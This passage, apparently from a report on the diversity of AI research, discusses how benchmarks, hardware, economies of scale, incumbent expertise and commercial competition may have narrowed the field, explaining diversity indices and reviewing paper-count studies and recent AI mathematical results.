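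A leaderboard also rewards how good a method is now rather than how fast it is improving. Suppose an established method scores 90 and gains a point a year, while a new one scores 80 and gains four. The new method will be ahead in the fourth year, but a student who needs publications in her second year has a strong reason to choose the old one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson, who write that gradually improving proven methods becomes "the safest research choice". This is a particularly clear case of the second prediction about the priority rule, because the new method earns no credit while it is catching up.

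### How a benchmark can help an outsider

Benchmarks have also helped unpopular methods win. DARPA's first speech competition, in 1987, matched a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical one from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams competing, it won easily. A committee of linguists would probably have taken longer to accept the statistical method.

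AlexNet is a similar case. Its design was close to a 1989 network's, but its developers trained it on graphics chips and increased the number of adjustable values from about 10,000 to 60 million. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, which tested programs on labelled photographs, its error rate was more than 10 percent lower than any rival's. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise".

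Koch and Peterson's own history also shows that benchmarks do not always make research uniform. For about 25 years after 1987, AI researchers used benchmarks while working on decision trees, Bayesian networks, neural networks and other methods. Limited data and computing power kept the methods' scores fairly close, so reviewers could also consider other merits. Variety declined after 2012, when researchers could raise a neural network's score by making it larger. Benchmarks probably strengthened the preference for deep learning, but cheaper computing was also needed, and this history cannot separate their effects.

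The argument and the reply are compatible. A benchmark helps an outsider whose method is ready to win, but harms one whose method needs ten years of mediocre scores first. One can judge which effect matters more in a field by looking at how promising methods fared before they set a record. If their developers could publish, get jobs and train students, the benchmark probably wasn't stopping researchers from pursuing different methods.

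The complaint is still current. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, criticise computational linguists for a growing obsession with tables of scores. They argue their case without measuring how varied research is, which counts of topics in AI papers show more directly.

### Famous mathematical problems as benchmarks

AI companies have recently taken benchmark culture into mathematics. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, published a declaration against it on 11 September 2026. They included Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that the declaration came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, explains that the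 signatories thought the matter too urgent for a wide consultation.

The medallists accept that language models can solve major problems, but object that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). Famous problems were useful milestones because anyone who solved one had usually found a new method. According to *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), the declaration also warns that producing true and false statements ever faster may destroy the fertile soil in which new ideas grow.

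Some mathematicians see a commercial race behind this. In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write an earlier declaration on AI and mathematics, described "a competition to the death" between the main laboratories. Harris thinks they are using mathematics to attract investors. If so, they have a reason to choose problems whose solutions will make news, regardless of how much mathematicians would learn from them.

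Kleinberg and Oren's model suggests why this might matter. Mathematicians may have given famous problems extra prestige partly to persuade people to attempt them, and those attempts produced new methods as a by-product. A company that wants the prestige can now gain it without necessarily producing a method people can use.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues that the meaning of understanding has changed before, as when mathematicians began to use computers in proofs. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. An AI system's proof may also take many mathematicians to interpret, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily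 a fault. OpenAI has promoted its products as a help to researchers, and in May 2026 it published a video in which Tao praised their potential.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, which shows that many share the concern but not that the harm is happening. One test is whether mathematicians later use the methods from AI proofs on other problems. If they often do, Nguyen's reply will look stronger, but if they mostly record that a statement is true and move on, the medallists will have been right about what the benchmark leaves out.

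Mathematicians' choices are another test, because a machine may solve any well-known problem before they do. By Kitcher's reasoning, some should move to questions that nobody has yet thought to ask. But Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told 정 that people instead give a language model many problems at once and publish the few it solves. Oum fears that this will cut off the young shoots of mathematics and leave a wasteland.

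## Measuring whether AI research has narrowed

One way to find out whether AI research has narrowed is to count the papers published on each topic. Researchers must choose which papers to count, how to sort them into topics, how to measure the differences between topics, and which diversity index to compute. Careful researchers also check whether their result holds under other choices. In AI it sometimes doesn't, and two large studies disagree about whether the field became more or less diverse after 2012.

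### Choosing papers and sorting them

The mix of topics at a conference can change because researchers publish in new places, even if they still study the same things. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracked where researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, published their papers. Until 2020, about 80 percent of their papers appeared at NLP conferences. By 2025 that share had fallen to 63 percent, while the share at general machine-learning conferences had risen from about 4 to 31 percent. Someone who counted papers only at the general conferences would see a surge in language research and might not realise that some of it came from researchers changing where they published.

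Nobody can read a hundred thousand papers, so researchers often use a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same papers. "Patient", "clinical" and "healthcare" might form one topic, and "click", "revenue" and "advertising" another. Most papers contain several topics in different proportions. The number of topics matters a lot, because all research on language might fall into one topic if there are ten, but into thirty if there are 500.

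Some indices also need a distance between each pair of topics. A common method treats topics as close if they often appear in the same papers. Suppose image recognition and video recognition each appear in 90 papers, and 80 papers contain both, so 100 papers contain at least one. The Jaccard distance is one minus the fraction of those 100 papers that contain both topics, or 1 − 80/100 = 0.2. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) uses the cosine distance, which compares two lists of numbers by the angle between them. If each topic's list records which papers contain it, the cosine distance in this example is 0.11. Both distances are 0 for topics that always appear together and 1 for topics that never do.

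These distances show which topics people write about together, not exactly how different the technologies are. People who propose a new network design usually compare it with the old one, so rival designs can look close.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Variety is the number of topics in a field. Balance is how evenly its papers are spread across those topics, and disparity is how different the topics are from one another. A field becomes more diverse when any of these increases while the others stay the same.

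Suppose 50 percent of a field's papers are about image recognition, 30 percent about video recognition and 20 percent about theorem proving. The distance between image and video recognition is 0.2, and theorem proving is 0.8 from both. If the shares are 80, 15 and 5 percent a few years later, balance has worsened, but variety and disparity have not changed.

The Herfindahl index, which economists also use to measure how concentrated a market is, adds up the squares of the shares:

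H = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

The index is the chance that two papers picked at random are about the same topic, so a higher figure means less diversity. It rises from 0.38 to 0.67. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular topics that would produce the same index. That number falls from 2.6 to 1.5.

Shannon entropy also measures balance, but a higher figure means more diversity:

E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

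Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.61. It gives more weight to small topics than the Herfindahl index does, so it is more sensitive to the loss of a minority approach.

Neither index takes account of disparity. If video recognition and theorem proving swapped shares, both would stay the same, even though the field would now have more work on something really different. The Rao–Stirling index includes the distances:

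R = the sum of dᵢⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ over all pairs of different topics, counting each pair in both orders

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, and the index is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. For the original shares, it is 2 × (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32. After the change, it is 0.12.

Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity can move in opposite directions. If a field went from 60 percent image recognition, 10 percent video recognition and 30 percent theorem proving to the original shares of 50, 30 and 20, its Herfindahl index would fall from 0.46 to 0.38, making it look more diverse. But its Rao–Stirling diversity would drop from 0.36 to 0.32, because people had left theorem proving, the most distinctive topic.

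The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure that ignores shares altogether. One way to calculate it is to join the two closest topics, then keep joining the closest remaining topics or groups until they form a single tree. The measure is the sum of the distances at which the joins happen:

W = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁

Image recognition and video recognition join at 0.2, and theorem proving joins them at 0.8, so the total is 1.0. Changes in the topics' shares don't affect the total, because the three topics and the distances between them stay the same. If the last paper on theorem proving disappeared, the total would drop to 0.2.

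| Measure | Shares of 50, 30 and 20% | Shares of 80, 15 and 5% | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl index | 0.38 | 0.67 | Variety and balance |
| Shannon entropy | 1.03 | 0.61 | Variety and balance |
| Rao–Stirling index | 0.32 | 0.12 | Variety, balance and disparity |
| Weitzman's measure | 1.0 | 1.0 | Variety and disparity |

Weitzman's measure helps show whether a field still has alternatives to fall back on. But it gives a topic with one paper as much weight as a topic with a thousand, so it can't show whether enough people work on an alternative to keep it going.

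### 110,000 papers on AI

Klinger and colleagues used indices of all these kinds. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. Just under 89,000 of these papers were in the site's four categories devoted to AI and machine learning.

Authors file many papers that apply AI under other subjects, so the researchers searched for those papers too. They listed the 20 terms most characteristic of each AI category, added terms that appear in similar contexts, and included any paper from outside those categories that used enough of these terms. They set the threshold partly by hand, because a low one let in economics papers about agents and preferences. The final collection had about 110,000 papers.

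Their topic model found 750 topics in the abstracts. They discarded 193, most of which were collections of stock academic phrases. They then calculated balance, Rao–Stirling diversity and Weitzman's measure, each in three ways, for example by using different distances.

Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and were flat from about 2017. Weitzman's measure grew earlier and more smoothly before levelling off. One version of it fell in 2020, but the data for that year cover only eight months, and fewer papers tend to contain fewer topics.

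To test these results, the researchers:

- used citations to find AI papers that their search for terms might have missed;
- replaced their topic model with an older one, which they ran twenty times with between 200 and 400 topics;
- drew 1,000 papers from each year, so that the flood of recent papers would not determine the topics.

Diversity generally still rose in the mid-2010s and then stagnated, and in some versions it declined. Weitzman's measure again behaved differently from the others.

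They also compared papers with a company author to papers without one. Because a larger collection usually covers more topics, they drew 1,000 papers published after 2015 from each group, and repeated this thirty times. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on advertising, recommendations and using graphics processors efficiently, while academics did more on medical scans, epidemics and the law.

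### What the study supports

Klinger and colleagues conclude that their findings are "broadly consistent" with the idea that AI research is narrowing, but they mostly found that its diversity stopped growing. By their measures, the field was still more varied than it had been five years earlier. They also rescaled each series to make the indices comparable, so their chart shows when diversity rose and fell but not by how much.

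Diversity rose just as deep learning took over, perhaps because the study measured the diversity of topics, while the concern is about the diversity of approaches. A method that spreads into new applications adds topics without adding approaches. Klinger and colleagues think that the spread of deep learning into new settings did increase diversity at first. They also found that topics typical of symbolic AI lost ground, which is more direct evidence about methods than the overall diversity indices.

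The comparison between organisations is the weakest part of the study. A regression on 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each relates the diversity of their research in 2018, 2019 and 2020 to whether they are companies, how much they published, and the year. Of the 18 estimates of the effect of being a company, 15 are negative, which would mean that companies' research is narrower.

All 18 estimates have at least one star in the printed table. A star is supposed to mean that chance alone would produce such a strong result less than 10 percent of the time, which requires a t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of at least about 1.65 in either direction. Only seven of the estimates reach that, and one of the others has a t-value of 0.15.

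Nine of the 18 estimates have a further problem because their regressions also adjust for each organisation separately. An organisation that was a company in 2018 was still one in 2020, so these regressions cannot separate the effect of being a company from everything else particular to that organisation. Klinger and colleagues report that the effect becomes stronger with this adjustment, but that may only reflect how their software dealt with the overlap. Of the nine estimates without the adjustment, eight are negative and four have large enough t-values. The equal samples of 1,000 papers are better evidence that companies' published research is narrower.

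Universities can be narrow too. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, after the researchers adjusted for the number of papers. These four universities are also among those that write the most papers with companies. But all six organisations publish a great deal, and the regression assumes that each doubling of output adds the same amount of diversity. If the gain shrinks as output grows, the biggest publishers will look narrow because of their size. Klinger and colleagues also warn that the estimates for individual organisations are very uncertain.

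### Did diversity rise or fall after 2012?

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, used a larger collection of papers and reached a different result. They sorted 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. They measured balance with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all topics are the same size and close to 1 if one of many topics has nearly all the papers. In the example of image recognition, video recognition and theorem proving, the coefficient would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

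The coefficient for AI fell until about 2012 and then rose, so balance began to worsen just when Klinger and colleagues found it improving. Zhou and colleagues suggest that deep learning overshadowed other topics. They present their result as consistent with earlier evidence of narrowing, which is true of the general idea but not of the timing.

The difference probably comes from the choice of papers. In the arXiv collection that Klinger and colleagues used, 94 percent of the AI papers date from after 2012. Before then, relatively few AI researchers posted their work there. As vision and language researchers joined them, the papers on the site would have become more varied even if the field had not. Drawing 1,000 papers from each year does not solve this, because the early papers still come from whoever used the site then. Zhou and colleagues used established conferences and journals, so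 their results are probably a better guide to the years around 2012.

Neither collection covers the period since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, studied the full text of 440,000 computer science papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured the average distance between pairs of papers from the same year, where two papers with no words in common have a distance of 1. This average is like a Rao–Stirling index that treats every paper as its own topic.

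The average distance in computer science fell almost linearly, while in mathematics and physics it barely changed. The decline began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. The fitted trends imply a total fall of about 0.03 using all words and about half that using technical terms. This is a small change on a scale from 0 to 1, but two random papers share so few words that the average is always close to 1.

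The study covers all of computer science, so the average distance between papers could fall just because AI has become a larger part of the field. Suppose two AI papers are 0.90 apart on average and all other pairs are 0.95 apart. If AI grows from 30 to 60 percent of computer science, the overall average falls from 0.946 to 0.932, even though AI research is as varied as before.

Some of the decline may also come from changes in how people write papers. In biology and medicine, most of an apparent loss of diversity disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and contributors. In computer science, the share of papers that follow the same order of seven sections, from abstract to references, rose from 1 to 19 percent over the decade.

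### The arrival of language models

Counts of conference papers show a more abrupt change since 2022. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 papers did. The number of papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

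Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, grew much more steadily, making up about 6 percent of papers in both 2017 and 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research is concentrating on fewer dominant themes, especially at ACL, the main conference on language. At NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences, older subjects have lost share but still account for many papers.

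They did not calculate a diversity index, but a rough calculation shows how much the growth of research on language models and diffusion models could have reduced diversity. If no paper is about both topics, and the rest of the field stayed as varied as 50 equally popular topics, the Herfindahl index would rise from about 0.020 in 2022 to 0.057 in 2025. That is equivalent to going from 51 equally popular topics to 18.

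The topics in decline are harder to identify. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compared the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 with the number in 2019–2021. The five topics that declined most were all in general machine learning, and included graph learning and offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded experience instead of new trials. Yet at the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, work on graph neural networks kept growing, and offline reinforcement learning reached 1.6 times its 2022 level. The conferences more than doubled in size over those years, so offline reinforcement learning's share of papers fell.

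Theoretical research lost share in the same way. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences, three of which were also in the keyword study. Theoretical papers fell from 10 percent of papers in 2014 to 6 percent in 2024. But the yearly total grew from 1,206 to 12,026, so the number of theoretical papers rose from about 120 to about 720.

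Whether this counts as a loss depends on why one cares about diversity. If the aim is to keep enough people working on an alternative to teach and improve it, 720 papers are better than 120. If researchers mainly read and build on whatever dominates their field, the falling share may matter more. All the balance indices use shares, and Klinger and colleagues concede that the indices may therefore underestimate the range of ideas in a growing field.

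### How much of the research is industry's

Companies' share of published AI research seems to have peaked around 2020. In the collection Klinger and colleagues studied, the 15 companies with the most papers contributed to about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019, and to just under a fifth in early 2020. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

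*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that papers written jointly by companies and universities have become a larger share of work at leading conferences since 2017 or 2018. These papers may be more like company research than university research. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) studied about 9,250 papers published with code. In samples of equal size, academic papers had more diverse topics than industry papers, as measured by Shannon entropy, and mixed teams' choices were closer to industry's. Only about 5 percent of the papers came from companies alone.

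Although companies were narrower in some respects, the code they released used a wider mix of programming languages than academic code did, perhaps because they were more often building something for others to use.

Language models spread through the conferences while companies' share of papers was falling. That fall should have made the field more varied if companies were narrowing AI mainly by adding narrow papers to the total. Companies could still have influenced what other people chose to study. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received an average of 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest, and still received about twice as many after adjustments for topic, year and number of institutions. That suggests influence, though people may also cite company papers because they are good.

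### What a count of papers misses

A company that publishes less may not be doing less research. Coakley and colleagues suggest that as AI has become more profitable, companies may have grown more reluctant to publish work close to their products. Companies may also no longer need conferences to get attention. Houssard found that only 4.7 percent of industry papers posted online went on to formal publication, compared with 23.2 percent of academic ones. A count of journal and conference papers will therefore miss a larger share of company research than of academic research.

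Nobody outside the companies can be sure how their unpublished work affects the diversity of AI research. The field is narrower than it looks if that work is mostly about making language models larger and cheaper, but more varied if the companies are testing alternatives. Patents and released software could provide some clues, and Klinger and colleagues recommend studying both.

Topic labels can also hide variety. The rough calculation for 2025 counted all 3,720 papers on language models as one topic. If those papers were split evenly among ten topics, the field would be equivalent to 40 equally popular topics instead of 18. That is still fewer than in 2022, but most of the apparent drop would disappear.

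Research on large language models does have some variety. For *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected papers on these models from 77 computer science conferences and used a topic model to sort the papers by area. At the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, the number of papers on retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, rose from 1 in 2023 to 97 in 2025. Papers on reasoning rose from 47 to 216 in a single year.

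The opposite mistake is to count one topic several times. Khanbayov and Kurban's popularity ranking lists "large language model" and "large language models" separately, as it does "diffusion model" and "diffusion models". An index of balance based on that list would make the field look more varied than it is. A Rao–Stirling index would do better if the distance between duplicates were close to zero.

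Whether to divide a label into narrower topics depends on what one is worried about. Retrieval and reasoning are different research problems, but the people who work on them may all be using transformers. Dividing language models into ten topics would therefore not address Llion Jones's concern that transformers have crowded out other designs. A more relevant figure is the number of papers on state space models, an alternative that, like a recurrent network, carries a compact summary of the text forward. Khanbayov and Kurban found 3 of these papers in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 42 in 2025, which was still only about 0.2 percent of that year's papers. The true number is probably higher, since a keyword search misses papers that use another name for the design.

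A better test of technological diversity would hold the purpose fixed and count the methods. For example, one could record whether each machine translation paper from a given year used hand-written rules, a recurrent network, a transformer or something else. If they all used transformers, the Herfindahl index for translation would be 1, no matter how many other topics the field covered.

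## Finding out whether commercial competition is the cause

Even if every machine translation paper used a transformer, counting the papers would not explain why. Companies might have feared losing to one another and dropped alternatives that would have taken longer to develop. They might also have tried the alternatives and found them worse, or already owned chips that ran transformers better than anything else.

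The table lists six possible causes. The middle column indicates whether each would still narrow a field with only one company.

| Possible cause | With only one company? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A race between companies | No | Companies drop slow projects soon after a strong rival appears |
| The merit of the dominant approach | Yes | Alternatives lose even with equal computing power and equally skilled developers |
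| Hardware that happens to suit it | Yes | Alternatives need less arithmetic but take longer on existing chips |
| Economies of scale in computing | Yes | Small experiments stay varied while the largest all use one design |
| Concentration of research in experienced companies | Yes | Newcomers take up a new approach before established companies do |
| Researchers' use of the same AI tools | Yes | People who share a tool choose more similar projects than people who don't |

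Only the first cause requires rivals, so the narrowness of AI research is weak evidence that companies are racing. Timing also limits how much shared tools can explain, because the diversity that Klinger and colleagues measured stopped growing in about 2017, five years before researchers could use chatbots to generate ideas.

### Chips that happen to suit the transformer

A research idea can win because it suits the computers people already own. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that this has often decided which ideas succeed, and that it can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. Neural networks benefited when video-game chips turned out to suit them. Klinger and colleagues cite research on a similar case in nuclear power, where early military demand favoured light water reactors, which were less suitable for civilian use.

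A graphics chip is fast when it does the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once, and much slower when it has to fetch scattered numbers from memory. A transformer's comparisons between words form large, regular tables, which the chip can multiply quickly.

*Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) shows how much hardware affects training speed. A graph neural network passes information only along particular links, such as the bonds in a molecule. A transformer is mathematically a graph neural network in which every item is linked to every other, so it requires far more arithmetic. Yet on current hardware, graph networks are "orders of magnitude slower to train" than transformers.

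Suppose a passage has 1,000 words. A network that compares each word with ten others makes 10,000 comparisons, while a transformer makes a million. If the chip performs the transformer's regular calculations 1,000 times as fast as the other network's, the transformer still finishes in a tenth of the time.

Whether this counts as merit depends on what the person choosing can change. The transformer is better for a student who needs results this year, because she cannot change the chip. A government that could pay for new kinds of chip should ask how alternatives to the transformer would perform on them.

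An early advantage in speed can also grow as it attracts investment and better tools. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a critique of the field's reliance on one design, argues that the resulting popularity can make a design look theoretically necessary, but accepts that this doesn't prove the alternatives are better.

Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised, because research ideas that don't suit them will become more expensive to pursue. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) also describes a benefit, which is that researchers make faster progress when they concentrate on what existing machines do well. Its example of an approach that might lose out is text diffusion, which generates text by refining a whole passage over several steps. That example is debatable, because graphics chips are also well suited to working on many words at once.

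All of this could happen without a race, although a race could make it worse. Designing a chip for an unproven kind of network takes years, and a company that fears losing next year's customers will buy the chips already on sale.

### The price of a large experiment

Even a monopolist would have reason to use a single approach for its largest project, because developing a design costs much more than copying it.

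Economies of scale also make alternatives harder to test, because small experiments can be a poor guide to large ones. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) retested 20 proposed improvements to transformers on models with 1 to 3 billion adjustable values, which is small by current standards. Most of the gains did not carry over. Anyone who proposes a new design therefore has to pay for a fairly large test before others have much reason to believe it works.

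This is also some evidence of the standard transformer's merit, since researchers have spent years trying to improve it and it has proved hard to beat. But the study tested changes to transformers, so it cannot show how well a quite different network would do after as many years of work.

Klinger and colleagues cite research by Ahmed and Wahed on a "compute divide" that separates large companies and their elite university partners from everyone else. If only a few organisations can afford to test an approach convincingly, the range of approaches depends on what those organisations want to try.

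### Why experienced companies keep to what they know

Research in the United States has become much more concentrated. Lensman (2025), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation*, calculates that the five public companies that spend the most on research (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta) now account for 22.5 percent of the national total, nearly double their share a decade earlier.

Lensman's theory explains how expertise in an old technology could hold back a new one, even if companies don't fear rivals. Companies get better at a technology by working on it, so an experienced company loses the benefit of its expertise by switching, while a newcomer has little to lose. This can deter an established company even if it would be good at the new technology, because it is much better at the old one.

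Suppose A is the old technology and B is the new one, which allows faster growth in the long run. In the simplest version of the model, where established companies do not learn from one another, a company works on B if

ηB × qB / (ρ + δ − ηB × s) ≥ ηA × qA / (ρ + δ − ηA × s).

Here *q* is the quality a company has already reached in each technology, η is how productive research on that technology is, and *s* is the number of scientists in each company. ρ is the discount rate, and δ is the rate at which companies close. Each side measures what a company gains by building on the quality it already has.

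In Lensman's numerical example, ηA is 0.026, ηB is 0.03, *s* is 2.1 and ρ + δ is 0.15. Suppose a newcomer can start with a quality of 1 in the old technology or 0.9 in the new one, because less is publicly known about the new one. The left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.27, so the newcomer chooses the new technology. For a company twice as good as the newcomer at the old technology, the left side is still 0.31 but the right side is 0.55, so it keeps the old one. With these figures, any company more than about 14 percent better than a newcomer at the old technology will stay with it, and roughly three-quarters of existing companies are.

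The new technology still wins in the end, because newcomers gradually replace the companies that close. But it would have failed if it had started with less than about 87 percent of the old technology's public knowledge. With between 79 and about 87 percent, newcomers would have chosen it at first, but discoveries by established companies would have kept improving the old technology until newcomers chose that instead.

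When the same number of scientists work in fewer, larger companies, everyone learns faster, which makes the new technology's long-run advantage more valuable. But established companies will also have built up more expertise in the old technology by the time the new one arrives. If companies discount the future heavily, this added expertise matters more, and concentration delays the new technology or prevents it from taking over. That happens in Lensman's main example, where a planner would also switch in more cases than the market does. With a low enough discount rate, concentration speeds up the change instead.

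The example leaves out learning between established companies, although Lensman's estimates suggest that they do learn from one another. When the model includes this learning, the outcome can depend on what companies expect, because each might switch only if it expects the others to.

### What patents show about established companies

To test the theory, Lensman matched 1.66 million American patents from 1980–2021 with 568 public companies. Lensman took a list of 1,148 new technologies from earlier research based on searching patents for two-word phrases absent from ordinary English before 1970.

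Companies seemed to build on their own past work. A company with 10 percent more past patents filed about 7 percent more new ones, after adjusting for research spending and other differences. Expertise was also fairly specific to each technology. Having 10 percent more past patents on a technology went with filing 3 to 5 percent more new patents on it, while having 10 percent more past patents of any kind went with filing 1 to 4 percent more.

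The main result is that companies at the 80th percentile of past patenting filed 23 percent fewer patents on a new technology in the ten years after it appeared than companies at the 20th percentile. After about ten years, the difference in the number of patents disappeared. Experienced companies still devoted a smaller share of their patents to the technology, which fits the idea that they return once others have done the early work.

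The list of technologies is rough. The ten with the most patents include "thermometer", dated to 1991, and "heat treating", dated to 1983, though both are far older. The comparison covers only public companies in the top tenth by number of patents, so it leaves out start-ups and universities. The analysis also does not measure how many rivals each company had, so it supports the idea that expertise ties companies to old technologies but does not show whether racing does too.

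### The companies that ignored mRNA

Vaccines made with messenger RNA (mRNA) are Lensman's main historical example. A conventional vaccine contains a weakened germ or one of its proteins, while an mRNA vaccine contains instructions that the patient's cells use to make the protein. Scientists discovered mRNA in 1961, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman solved the last big technical problem in using it as a medicine. Weissman later recalled that they expected the phones to ring but "didn't get a single call."

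Universities and independent institutes did most of the early work. Four young companies, Moderna, BioNTech, CureVac and RNARx, then contributed much more to the technology than the twenty largest drug companies did. The large companies remained more active in conventional vaccines.

Lensman rejects two common explanations for the large companies' reluctance: fear of damaging their existing sales and inability to do the work. The two kinds of vaccine often have different uses, partly because mRNA vaccines need very cold storage, and the young companies were pursuing diseases for which no vaccine existed. Several large companies have also since taken up the work.

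A simpler explanation has not been ruled out: the large companies thought mRNA was unlikely to work. That would have been a good guess for most unproven technologies. People rarely write case studies of start-ups that bet on a technology that failed, so one success cannot show that newcomers judge better than established companies. It does show that it is useful for somebody outside those companies to have enough money to try.

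### When more competitors help and when they hurt

Lensman's theory and the one by Bryan and colleagues can both be right, despite appearing to contradict each other, because they describe different situations. In Lensman's, spreading the same scientists across more companies can help a new technology, while in the other, adding competitors pushes companies towards quick projects.

In the model by Bryan and colleagues, being first matters and every company is equally good at both projects. Lensman deliberately leaves out competition between companies' products, so no company loses customers by being slow, but companies differ in what they are good at.

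Dividing a company with a thousand AI researchers into ten companies with a hundred each should help if the new technology would serve different customers, as automated drug discovery would. This is because some of the ten will have less invested in the old technology and no race to lose. Lensman gives a similar example for AI, in which the old technology is adding AI to office software and internet search.

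A replacement for the transformer inside a chatbot is a harder case, because it would compete for the same customers. The ten companies would be less attached to transformers than the single large one, but each would have more reason to fear that a rival will release a small improvement first. Which effect is stronger depends on how much companies lose by being late and how much of their expertise would carry over to the new design.

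New companies' choices can help separate the two theories. If they take up the slow alternative while large companies neglect it, expertise is probably the main obstacle. If they too make small improvements to transformers because investors want a product within a year, the race matters more, and creating more companies will not help much.

### What the dominant approach has achieved

People who think the field was right to concentrate have much better evidence than they had in 2022. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public AI models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes human testers. In METR's original measurements, the length of task the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon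 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced discoveries in three fields in October 2026. One was a proof, in every dimension, of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the proof uses a new auxiliary equation and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day.

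The same model developers refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which hundreds of papers about the difficulty of computational problems had relied. They also proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists as a rigorous theory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 188 papers from a single unreleased model, on subjects from graph colouring to quantum computing.

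Progress has not obviously slowed as more people have joined in. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. A planner would keep most researchers on an approach that was advancing this quickly. Working on the dominant approach may even be the quickest way to replace it, if language models can help people develop something better.

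This evidence does not settle whether the last few researchers to join an approach contribute much. An approach can have high returns overall even when the tenth team working on the same improvement adds almost nothing. As in the example of ten teams and two methods, the main method's promise does not justify having nobody work on the alternative.

It is also unclear which design deserves the credit. OpenAI has not released the model behind the 188 papers, so outsiders cannot tell how much it differs from the 2017 transformer. Some of OpenAI's proofs, including the one about local smoothing, also have versions in Lean, which comes from the tradition of formal logic that deep learning had supposedly crowded out. If nobody had maintained that tradition, people would have needed far longer to trust those proofs.

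### Which of the old complaints have survived

Around 2020, critics said that deep learning systems failed on inputs unlike their training data, used too much energy, learned prejudices and private information from huge uncurated datasets, and could not explain their outputs.

The first complaint, that models just repeat their training data, has held up least well, because a model that proves a previously unproved conjecture is doing more than that. Models are still weak at work whose quality is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

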